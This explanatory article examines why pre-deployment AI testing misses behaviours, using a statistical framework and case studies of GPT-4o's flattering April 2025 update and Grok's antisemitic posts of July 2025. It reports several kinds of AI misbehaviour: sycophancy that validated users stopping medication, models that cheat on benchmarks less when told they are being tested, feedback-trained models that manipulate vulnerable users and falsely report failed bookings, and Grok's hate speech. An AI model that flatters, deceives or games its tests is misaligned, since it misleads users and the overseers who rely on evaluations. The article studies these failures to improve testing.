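# How AI developers diagnose why pre-deployment testing missed a behaviour

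## How AI models are tested before release, and how tests can miss a behaviour

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, is a computer program that responds to what a user types by producing text and, increasingly, by carrying out tasks on a computer. Developers train a model on very large amounts of text rather than programming its behaviour line by line. They then train it further with reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of response more likely and others less likely. Nobody can tell by examining the trained model what it will do in every situation, so developers test each new version before they release it.

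Sometimes the released model still does something its developer did not expect. The developer may then publish a post-mortem, an account of what happened, why it happened, and why nobody caught it earlier. The last part is often the hardest to establish, because a test can miss a behaviour in several different ways that look alike from the outside.

### The usual checks

Most testing begins with evaluations, which are fixed sets of tasks or prompts with a scoring method. Developers call an evaluation "offline" when no real users take part. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, while a second language model, called a grader, often scores open-ended behaviour using written instructions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company runs offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and treats the scores as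 a proxy for how useful people will find the model.

Safety evaluations check whether a model gives harmful answers, for instance to someone who wants to hurt others or is in a crisis. A developer can make an evaluation "blocking", so that a bad result stops the launch, or just monitor the score. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's blocking evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users. It used its evaluations of deception and made-up facts more to track progress, and could release a model despite poor results on them.

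Expert staff also spend time just talking to the new model, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Their impressions can't be turned into a percentage, but the staff may notice something no one thought to test for.

Red teaming is the deliberate attempt to provoke failures, and the attackers can be employees, outside specialists or other AI systems. Developers report their tests at release in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives results against an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan. The attacker gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Outside testers often have little time. Apollo Research, a safety lab, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

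Developers test with real users late in the process, through A/B tests and gradual rollouts. In an A/B test, some users get the new version and others the old, and the developer compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences between two answers, and how much they use the product. In a gradual rollout, the developer sends the new version to a growing share of users and watches for trouble, with the earlier version ready for a rollback. Both methods already count as release, and the users bear any harm. Companies can learn from their own employees' use first, though OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra now includes a blocking evaluation before even internal use.

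### Two questions that are easy to merge

What caused a behaviour and why testing missed it are separate questions, and manufacturers have long had a routine for keeping them apart. It is called the "eight disciplines", or 8D, and is common in the car industry. In the outline given in ASQ's *Eight Disciplines 8D*, the fourth step requires a team to find out why the problem occurred and why it went unnoticed at the time. Siemens' *8D report* calls these the "occur cause" and the "escape cause". For example, a bracket may crack because of a bad alloy and reach the customer because the lamp at the inspection bench was too dim, and a better alloy would not fix the lamp.

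The same distinction applies to AI incidents. In April 2025, an update caused GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, to flatter its users. OpenAI suspected a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up clicks. It separately reported that none of its launch evaluations had tracked flattery.

A training change is a change in data, reward signals or method that makes a new version of a model behave differently from the last. It explains why the model has a behaviour, but seldom why testing missed it. If a new reward signal makes a model more prone to some behaviour, the model will have the same tendency during testing, and a test that posed the right situations and scored them properly would detect the behaviour. Training can contribute to a miss by making a model better at recognising tests, or by giving it abilities that lead users into situations nobody had tried, but someone still has to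 explain what about the test caused it to miss the behaviour.

### What a test estimates

A little notation makes the possible answers easier to keep apart. Let x stand for a kind of situation, such as a request for medical advice or a long coding session. D(x) is the share of real use that falls into situation x. Let r(x, m, e) be the probability that model m, running in environment e, shows the behaviour in that situation. The environment takes in everything around the model: the software, tools, settings and hardware, and the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions the developer places before the user's messages. Then:

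incidence in use = Σₓ D(x) · r(x, m, e)

A behaviour's incidence is the sum, across all situations, of how common each situation is multiplied by how often the behaviour occurs there. Suppose a model gives reckless encouragement in 1% of conversations about personal decisions and never anywhere else. If those conversations make up 2% of use, the incidence is 0.02%, or 20 per 100,000. If they grow to 20% of use, the incidence rises to 200 per 100,000, even though the model has not changed.

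A test tries to estimate that sum, but it has its own mix of situations T, its own copy of the model m′ and its own environment e′. It also has a scorer, which flags the behaviour with some probability s(x) when it occurs. So what the developer can expect to see is:

expected share of trials flagged = Σₓ T(x) · s(x) · r(x, m′, e′)

(This expression omits the term for a scorer's false alarms, because they don't cause a behaviour to be missed.) The developer sees only a count from a limited number of trials, n, and for a rare behaviour that count may well be zero. Each of the usual explanations for a miss changes a particular part of the expression.

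| Explanation | What it means | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | A kind of situation or behaviour occurs in use, and no test included or scored it | T(x) = 0, or s(x) = 0 |
| Distribution shift | The mix of situations in the test differs from the mix in use, often because use has changed | T(x) ≠ D(x) |
| Elicitation failure | The test poses the right task but does not draw out what the model can do or would do in use | r is lower in the test, for what looks like the same x |
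| Environment mismatch | The software, tools, settings or hardware differ between test and use | e′ ≠ e |
| Different version tested | The developer tested one version and released another | m′ ≠ m |
| Insensitive scorer | The behaviour appeared in the test and the scorer let much of it pass | s(x) well below 1 |
| Too few trials | The test matched use, but the behaviour was too rare to turn up | n too small |

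**The mix of situations.** A coverage gap, where a test leaves out a situation entirely, is in a sense the extreme case of distribution shift, but reweighting the results can't correct it. If a test includes every situation but in the wrong proportions, a developer that knows the right proportions can correct the estimate by weighting each result by D(x)/T(x), the situation's share of deployment divided by its share of the test. If the test leaves a situation out, T(x) is zero and there are no results to weight. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that its automated behavioural audit had "relatively thin coverage" of scenarios with several AI agents and of very long tasks.

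Many safety tests deliberately concentrate on hard cases because that is where failures are, so their results are a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that error rates on its most difficult prompts are "not representative of average production traffic". Small differences between situations can also change the results a great deal. In one simulated cybersecurity exercise, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute recorded out-of-scope attacks by GPT-6 Astra in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A test set with only the second wording would have put the rate of such attacks at about a thirtieth of the rate found with the first.

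Elicitation fails when a test presents the right situation but gets an unrepresentative response. The tester may have used a clumsy prompt or allowed too little time for a hard task. The model may also have recognised that it was being tested, which is called evaluation awareness and may or may not change what it does. When the pseudonymous researcher peralice added one line to a task telling Claude Fable 5.2 that the environment was part of a benchmark, its rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, so a tester cannot assume that the effect carries over from one model to the next. Testers can also know that a model is aware without knowing how this affects its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's card for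 Mythos 5.2 gives neither the size nor the direction of the effect.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes this as one of three persistent weaknesses of ordinary evaluations, along with narrow coverage and unrepresentative prompts. The paper proposes replay, in which the new model is given the opening of a real past conversation and writes its own next response. This brings T close to D and removes most of the cues that the model is being tested.

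Users interact with a whole system, so testing one model in it can miss behaviour that they see. Fable 5.1, for example, comes with filters that pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that in one of Gray Swan's coding tests, the older model answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. The attacks succeeded in 9.77% of those cases, and in none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Testing Fable 5.1 without the filters would have given an accurate result for that model, but users in those scenarios would rarely have received its answers.

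Mismatches also arise by accident. Gray Swan discovered that earlier runs it had labelled "without thinking" (without the step in which a model reasons before it answers) had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health evaluation after finding a misconfiguration. Neither error concerned a dangerous behaviour, but both affected published results before anyone noticed them.

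Developers save "snapshots" of a model throughout training and may test several of them. Anthropic states that its results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. Outside testers may get an earlier snapshot, as Apollo did, and how well their results apply to the released model then depends on how much the model changed afterwards.

A test can elicit a behaviour and still miss it if the scoring doesn't detect it. In *Anthropic*, Willison quotes the company's September 2025 post-mortem on a period of degraded answers, in which the company said its evaluations had missed the problem partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". An evaluation that checks only the final answer will give full marks to a model that made a mistake and then corrected it, even though a user watching it work would have seen the mistake. Deception is hard to score for a different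 reason. Williams and colleagues note that detecting it often depends on the model revealing its intent in its written reasoning, which future models may do less clearly.

### When someone did see it

The formula doesn't cover failures in which the people in charge release a model despite a correct warning from a test or a tester. This happened in part with GPT-4o. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because the evaluation scores and A/B results were good.

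"Insufficient testing" is an incomplete diagnosis of such a case, because more trials do not help if the result cannot stop a launch. Investigators then need to examine how the organisation weighs different kinds of evidence, using memos and meeting notes rather than transcripts of the model. The distinction between too little testing and poor weighing of evidence is not always clear, though. A vague impression from two or three experts is weak evidence, and overruling it looks much worse in hindsight than it may have looked on the day. Judging the decision fairly would require knowing how often such impressions come up before launches that go well.

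### How rare is too rare?

Intuition is a poor guide to how many trials a test needs to catch a rare behaviour. Of the twenty kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked in GPT-5.4, five occurred less than once in 10,000 responses in real use.

Suppose a behaviour occurs in one of every 10,000 responses, and a developer tests for it with 1,000 trials that perfectly represent real use and a scorer that never makes a mistake. Each trial has a 0.9999 chance of not showing the behaviour, so the chance that none of them shows it is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. With 30,000 trials, that chance falls to about 5%. A service that gives 100 million responses a day would produce the behaviour around 10,000 times a day.

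A test that finds no cases of a behaviour still limits how common it is likely to be. Under the "rule of three", zero cases in n trials rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above roughly 3/n. For 1,000 trials that is 0.3%, thirty times the true rate in this example. Comparing two versions of a model takes more responses. A developer needs something like 235,000 from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that a behaviour has doubled from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000.

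This calculation depends on how well the test prompts represent real use. Developers often run each prompt many times, but whether that helps depends on how the risk is spread across situations. Suppose the behaviour occurs every time in one situation out of 10,000 and never elsewhere. Running each of 1,000 prompts 30 times gives 30,000 trials, yet the test still misses the behaviour about 90% of the time, because repeating a safe prompt adds no information. If the same overall incidence were spread evenly, so that every situation carried a one-in-10,000 risk, those 30,000 trials would miss the behaviour only 5% of the time.

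Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this problem of scale in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day, so a test can miss failures even when its mix of queries matches real use. For each query, they measure the probability p of a bad response rather than recording a single yes or no. Much of the risk tends to come from the few queries with the highest p. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and find that the highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so one can fit a line on a small test and extend it. When they used 900 queries about dangerous substances to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. The method is useful but rough, and because it assumes that test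 queries and real ones come from the same mix, it helps when a test has too few queries but doesn't fix gaps in coverage.

Finding a behaviour that nobody has named takes more than one sighting. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour once it had appeared ten times in the sample. With about 700,000 responses, and allowing for up to ten new kinds at once, they could expect to catch any that occurred in more than about one in 35,000 responses (0.003%). If they had been looking for one known behaviour, and a single sighting had been enough, they could have caught it at rates down to about one in 230,000. Even a very large test is likely to miss much rarer behaviours. In their example, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

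### Why one incident can fit several explanations

Because the terms in the formula multiply, the effects of separate faults in a test multiply too. In the earlier example, the behaviour occurs once in 10,000 responses and the test has 30,000 trials, so the chance of seeing nothing is 5%. If the situations that provoke the behaviour are ten times rarer in the test than in use, and the scorer catches half of the cases, that chance rises to 86%. Fixing only the scorer lowers it to 74%, while fixing only the mix of situations lowers it to 22%. Both faults contribute to the miss, the mix more than the scorer, and a large enough number of trials would overcome either.

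Post-mortems can be hard to trust on this point because they work backwards through the same arithmetic. The developer starts from a clean test and a bad outcome, which could result from a low T, a low s, a small n, a reluctant model, or many combinations of these. An explanation that fits the incident therefore doesn't rule out the others. To rule them out, an investigator has to change one term and hold the others fixed, for example by running the old test on the released version or rescoring the old responses with a better grader. Williams and colleagues did something like this for their own forecasts, and traced the largest errors mainly to the environment and much less to the mix of conversations.

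Tests can miss a behaviour for several reasons at once. In April 2026 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about its coding tool to three separate changes, each of which had affected different users on a different schedule. One was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which seems like a coverage gap. There was also an environment mismatch, because many staff were not using the exact public build. Even when staff did test public builds, an unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic did not say which of these mattered most, and perhaps it could not.

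The evidence is better for another of the three changes, an instruction to keep answers short. The original evaluations had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines of the system prompt to see what each one did, a method called ablation. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop in performance. The harm could have been measured before release, but the original evaluations were too narrow to detect it.

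## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is one of the best-known cases of a model that passed its tests and then misbehaved. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. By OpenAI's own account, it not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Anthropic measured the effect of one instruction on Claude Code by removing that instruction and running the tests again, but OpenAI published no such experiment when it explained the GPT-4o update.

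### From release to rollback

OpenAI rolled out the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, and complaints started right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). More seriously, ChatGPT reassured people who said they had stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*.

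OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend and decided by Sunday, 27 April, that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The quick fix led to a wrong diagnosis, that a phrase in the system message had caused the flattery. An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, posted that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now "found an antidote". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) then compared leaked copies of the old and new messages. The old one told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later said that the phrase about vibes was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the message long before the behaviour changed.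 An instruction can suppress a behaviour that comes from elsewhere, so a fix that works is poor evidence about the cause. The timing was better evidence, since a phrase that was already there can't explain the change by itself.

### Two explanations in four days

OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. It attributed the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback" and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised better training, more guardrails and more evaluations, but did not explain why the existing tests had missed the flattery.

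OpenAI gave much more detail in its post of 2 May. It listed the main changes in the update, described its tests, admitted that it had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, and disclosed that it had released the model despite the doubts of some expert testers. Willison, who had found the first post "relatively thin", compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

The two posts differ in how they describe OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which matters for the diagnosis. In April OpenAI described the clicks as something it used in shaping its models generally. In May it wrote that this update had "introduced an additional reward signal" based on them. Both can be true if the company had previously used the clicks less directly, but neither post makes clear how new this suspected factor was.

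### What made the model flatter people

OpenAI makes many small adjustments to its training, tests each one separately, and combines them into one model. The April update included changes to user feedback, memory (the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations) and data freshness, among others. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The user feedback probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

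Several changes that are harmless on their own can add up in this way. Suppose that training scores each answer on two signals. A frank answer gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user approval, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer scores higher when w exceeds 0.25. Suppose also that w starts at zero and two separate changes each add 0.15 to it. With either change alone, the frank answer still scores higher, by 0.725 to 0.645. With both, the flattering answer does, by 0.69 to 0.65. A developer that tested each change separately would therefore have approved both. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the real ones.

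The example also shows why it may be hard to measure each change's contribution. Removing either change from the combined version would bring the frank answer back, so an ablation that removed one at a time would make each look like the whole cause. Adding one at a time would make neither look like a cause. To separate the effects properly, OpenAI would have to train a version with every combination of changes, or eight versions for three changes and 32 for five. Neither post reports an ablation or gives any one change's share of the effect.

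OpenAI was cautious in its May post. It called its account an "early assessment", and wrote that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback was "likely" to have amplified the shift. It was even more cautious about memory, saying it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who with their colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, give a firmer account. They write that teams met on the Monday, examined the ingredients of the update and "discovered the culprit", which was too much weight on the exchanges that users had liked. They don't describe how the teams established this. Later retellings dropped the caution. The forum post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* states that the sycophancy "derived from OpenAI training on user feedback".

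There is independent evidence that training on user ratings can make a model tell users what they want to hear. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), published five months before the update, describes training a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model behaved almost entirely well at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement, and claiming to have made bookings that had failed. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such answers, the model learned to recognise those users from cues in the conversation and behaved properly with everyone else. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but the users were language models and the researchers designed the situations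 to make the problem possible, so it doesn't establish that the same thing happened in GPT-4o.

A more recent result seems to point the other way. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models. By the end of the stage in which a model imitates example responses, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after the next stage, in which a model learns from people's preferences between answers. This preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

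This is only limited evidence against OpenAI's account. Yang and colleagues studied where a model's sycophancy originates, whereas OpenAI had to explain an increase between two versions of the same model, and none of the three open models was trained on live users' clicks. But each GPT-4o update involved new post-training, which at OpenAI includes imitating example responses as well as learning from reward signals. A change in those examples could therefore have contributed to the increase, and OpenAI can't rule that out without an ablation.

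### Why a test of approval could not catch it

Before the release, OpenAI compared several candidate versions in A/B tests, and one known internally as HH won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

For most faults, an A/B test with real users is the best test a developer has, because it tries the model intended for release in the actual product and in real situations. In this case, the problem was the scoring. Sycophancy is a way of winning approval, and the test counted approval as success, so the fault raised the model's score instead of merely going undetected.

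More data would have made the misleading result look more certain. Suppose that HH differs from the old version in only one answer in ten, where it flatters more, and that users prefer the flattering answer 70% of the time and split evenly on everything else. HH then wins 52% of all comparisons. Over 10,000 comparisons the standard error is half a percentage point, so HH's lead over an even split is four standard errors, which a developer would take for a real improvement. Over 100,000 comparisons the lead is more than twelve standard errors. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but HH's lead in this example comes from users' preference for flattery.

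The A/B test also wasn't independent of the training. Among other things, it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which OpenAI had just added to the reward signals. If a model learns a bad way to get thumbs-up clicks, counting those clicks can't show how the model got them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, as happens when a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down (quoted by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, 2025).

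OpenAI's first explanation implies that taking a longer view would have helped, and perhaps it would. People may appreciate being told they are right "at least in the moment", as Fortune (2026) put it in a report on a study of sycophantic advice, but regret it later. However, the daily return rate, which reflects behaviour at least a little beyond a single answer, also favoured HH. Users who return each day for flattery will appear satisfied in the usage figures.

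Users in the A/B test liked HH, but the public objected strongly within hours, and it is still unclear why. The complaints may have come from a vocal minority whose dislike was hidden by the test's averages. Or users may enjoy flattery at first and tire of it after many answers. OpenAI has published nothing that would distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the test conversations probably contained evidence of the problem, and a grader looking for flattery rather than clicks might have found it.

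### A missing test and an overruled warning

OpenAI said it had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. This admission was against the company's interest and nobody has disputed it, so it settles that there was a coverage gap. Sycophancy was already a known problem. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic, and a competitor, Anthropic, had developed an evaluation for the behaviour in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its launch process.

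The behaviour was not too rare for a test of ordinary size to catch, because a handful of people noticed something wrong just by talking to the model. A shift in how people used ChatGPT is a more plausible explanation. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use it for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and a test set that lagged behind would have had too little of it. Yet the model also flattered people about cereal cafes, so the shift may explain why the flattery was dangerous better than it explains why the tests missed it. The role of memory is harder to judge. Lambert points out that features that vary by user are extremely hard to test, because the developer has to invent a range of typical users. OpenAI has not said whether its offline evaluations included stored memories. If they did not, they would have missed whatever memory added.

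The coverage gap is only part of the explanation, because OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had tried HH before launch and warned that it felt off. In the May post, OpenAI said it then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

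Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. According to OpenAI, sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific complaint, that HH tried too hard to prolong conversations and affirmed users in "over-the-top language". Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal test results, and OpenAI did acknowledge that it had been discussing the risk "for a while". The difference matters because the people who made the decision could have set aside a vague unease about style in good faith, but if they knew that their own specialists thought the model was sycophantic, they overrode a correct diagnosis. The internal messages that would show which happened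 are not public. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* takes the harsher view, that OpenAI went ahead "despite recognized issues".

OpenAI's launch rules seem to have mattered at least as much as its lack of a sycophancy evaluation. Under the same rules, a poor sycophancy score might not have stopped the launch, just as a poor deception score might not have, especially with strong A/B results beside it. If the Model Behavior team had been able to block a release, HH would probably not have gone out on 25 April even without a new evaluation, or at least not without a closer look.

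Besides leaving a gap in the testing, the lack of a sycophancy test probably weakened the testers' warning. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check before the release, nearly all of them positive, and writes that AI researchers are trained to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. The testers' impression was easy to overrule because no measurement supported it. A sycophancy score that supported their impression might have changed the decision, even without a formal power to block the release.

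It is uncertain whether such a test would have given a bad score. Steven Adler, who formerly led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, raised this question in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* a week after the post-mortem. In the 2024 experiment with simulated users, Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran their manipulative models through two existing sycophancy benchmarks and one for toxic language, and the scores often hardly differed from the original model's. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, there was no difference. Adding ordinary safety data to the training even improved the scores while leaving the harmful behaviour largely in place. HH's flattery was far less selective, so it should have been easier to catch, but that would still have depended on the test used.

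### What outsiders could measure

Outside tests came too late or tested the wrong version. After the rollback, CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether its reporter was a god, and ChatGPT answered that "no evidence supports that any human is an actual deity". This is a single answer, and there is none from the week before to compare it with. In *Introducing the Glazing Score*, the security researcher Joseph Thacker (2025) published a set of flattery tests on 30 April, after OpenAI had removed the faulty version from ChatGPT.

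The best outside measurement of GPT-4o from that spring comes from the benchmark *ELEPHANT* (2025), which compares models' answers to personal questions with those of humans and checks whether an answer protects the user's self-image when it should challenge it. Myra Cheng, one of its creators, told VentureBeat that the team had used a version from late 2024, before the April update. That version already had some of the highest rates of social sycophancy among the models tested.

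In March, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders were already receiving strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. GG, the version that OpenAI restored in April after withdrawing the HH update, was also too flattering. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI chose GG because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The April changes can therefore explain a sudden increase in flattery, but not all of it, and the rollback removed only the increase. A launch test comparing HH with GG would also have used a baseline that was already too flattering.

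Nobody outside OpenAI can now run the proper comparison. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), the last dated snapshot of GPT-4o is from November 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI also removed the version available to developers as "chatgpt-4o-latest".

### Flattery tests since then

In the May post, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to treat problems with personality, deception or reliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. That last promise directly addresses the decision to overrule the testers. OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could try a model before release.

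OpenAI appears to have introduced the tests. When it made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, after complaints that the model was cold, it announced that "internal tests show no rise in sycophancy" (quoted in Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone*). OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, describes new evaluation sets, including one on emotional reliance. It is harder to tell from outside the company whether a bad result or a tester's unease has since stopped a launch.

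Sycophancy is hard to measure. *Syco-bench* has four tests, including whether a model sides with the user against a friend and whether it plays along with delusions. Models' results on one test are only weakly related to their results on the others, so a developer with a single flattery test might still miss HH's particular kind. *FIGS* (2026) objects that ELEPHANT counts warmth towards sycophancy. It tested deliberately cold replies, which passed ELEPHANT, although most failed a separate check on whether the user got an appropriate amount of validation. A developer that trained against such a score could end up with a model that is merely unfriendly. Anthropic's broader audit scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.60 for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10, against 1.77 for Opus 5, after about 4,000 automated investigations of each. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cautions that these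 figures are not a percentage of everyday conversations.

User approval has also continued to influence OpenAI's decisions. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it after users protested, and did not retire it until February 2026. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

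## Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

Ten weeks after OpenAI withdrew its flattering update, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to explain a worse failure. Unlike OpenAI, it reported an ablation. xAI's chatbot, Grok, has an account on X, the social network Musk also owns, and replies in public when a user types "@grok" in a post.

On 8 July 2025, the Grok account praised Hitler, spread antisemitic conspiracy theories and gave itself a nickname based on Hitler's name. It also posted instructions for raping users, according to *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025), a release from the office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer. Members of Congress wrote in their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that the account had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour.

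### xAI's diagnosis

xAI published its explanation on the Grok account in the night of 11 to 12 July, and the Dutch page *Groks instructies* reproduces it. The company traced the problem to "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which was separate from the language model. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, this update began adding a set of "deprecated", or retired, instructions to what the model received. xAI switched off the account's replies at about 3:13 p.m. the next day. That is 16 hours and 13 minutes later, which matches xAI's own figure of 16 hours.

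The set contained eleven instructions, and xAI wrote that it had singled out three through "multiple ablations and experiments". One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritise engaging the user over its core values, and to reinforce whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. This can escalate, because once Grok matches a hostile post, its reply becomes part of the thread and adds to the hostility that the next reply matches.

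xAI's paraphrases are less reliable than its list. Later in the same statement, it quotes an instruction to "follow the tone and context", a phrase that does not occur among the eleven. Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, wrote to lawmakers in August of a directive to "strictly reflect the user's tone", as reported in Jewish Insider's *Grok's antisemitic rants the result of 'unintended update'* (2025). The original has no "strictly". Anyone trying to repeat the experiment would need the exact words.

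### What removing an instruction can show

Investigators ablate an instruction by collecting posts that drew bad replies and running them through the model again, first with the full set of instructions and then with one line deleted and everything else the same. A model's answers vary between runs, so investigators need to run each post many times to compare the rates of bad replies. Anthropic later used the same method to find the harm done by Claude Code's length instruction.

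If deleting the line sharply reduces the rate of bad replies, the line was needed for the effect, at least in that model and alongside those other instructions. The result doesn't show that the line would be enough to produce the effect in another model or with different instructions.

People sometimes confuse whether a prompt change was enough to cause a behaviour with whether it was necessary. In *No Grok No* (2025), written before xAI gave its explanation, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that a change to Grok's published prompt could have caused the posts by itself. He was confident that the same line would have done nothing comparable in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He may well be right about those models, but Grok had different training and different surrounding instructions, so the line could still have been necessary for its posts.

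An ablation can also miss a cause. Two of xAI's three lines overlap, because both push Grok to blend into the conversation. Suppose the full set of instructions produces 100 bad replies in 1,000 runs, deleting either of these lines leaves 90, and deleting both leaves 5. An investigator who removed one line at a time would dismiss both, although together they account for nearly all the effect. As with GPT-4o's training changes, the remedy is to test combinations. Eleven instructions allow 2,048 combinations, but each test takes little compute because nobody has to retrain the model.

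xAI did not report whether it removed lines singly or in groups, how many runs it made, or how far the rate fell. It also did not say what else was in the prompt during the experiments. This is a serious omission, because an ablation gives no information about anything that stays the same in every run.

### The published prompt

xAI had been publishing Grok's system prompts since May 2025. Over the weekend of 4 July, it added lines telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. On the morning of 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, connected users' complaints of political bias with the new instructions. xAI deleted them that night, according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"* (2025), and Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American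 Immigration Council suggested that they might have caused the outburst.

The dates suggest that the prompt's permission to be politically incorrect was not the whole cause of the posts. The permission was in the prompt by 6 July, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, at least a day before the worst posts. On 15 July, xAI restored a prompt with a similar permission, and The Decoder's history of the changes mentions no second round of antisemitic posts. The comparison is imperfect because xAI had released a new model, Grok 4, in the meantime.

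The update that xAI blames went live late on Monday, 7 July, so it cannot explain Grok's earlier posts. Swindle reported in *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* that Grok had already repeated an antisemitic trope over the weekend, and the Daily Dot mentioned strange posts going back to 5 July.

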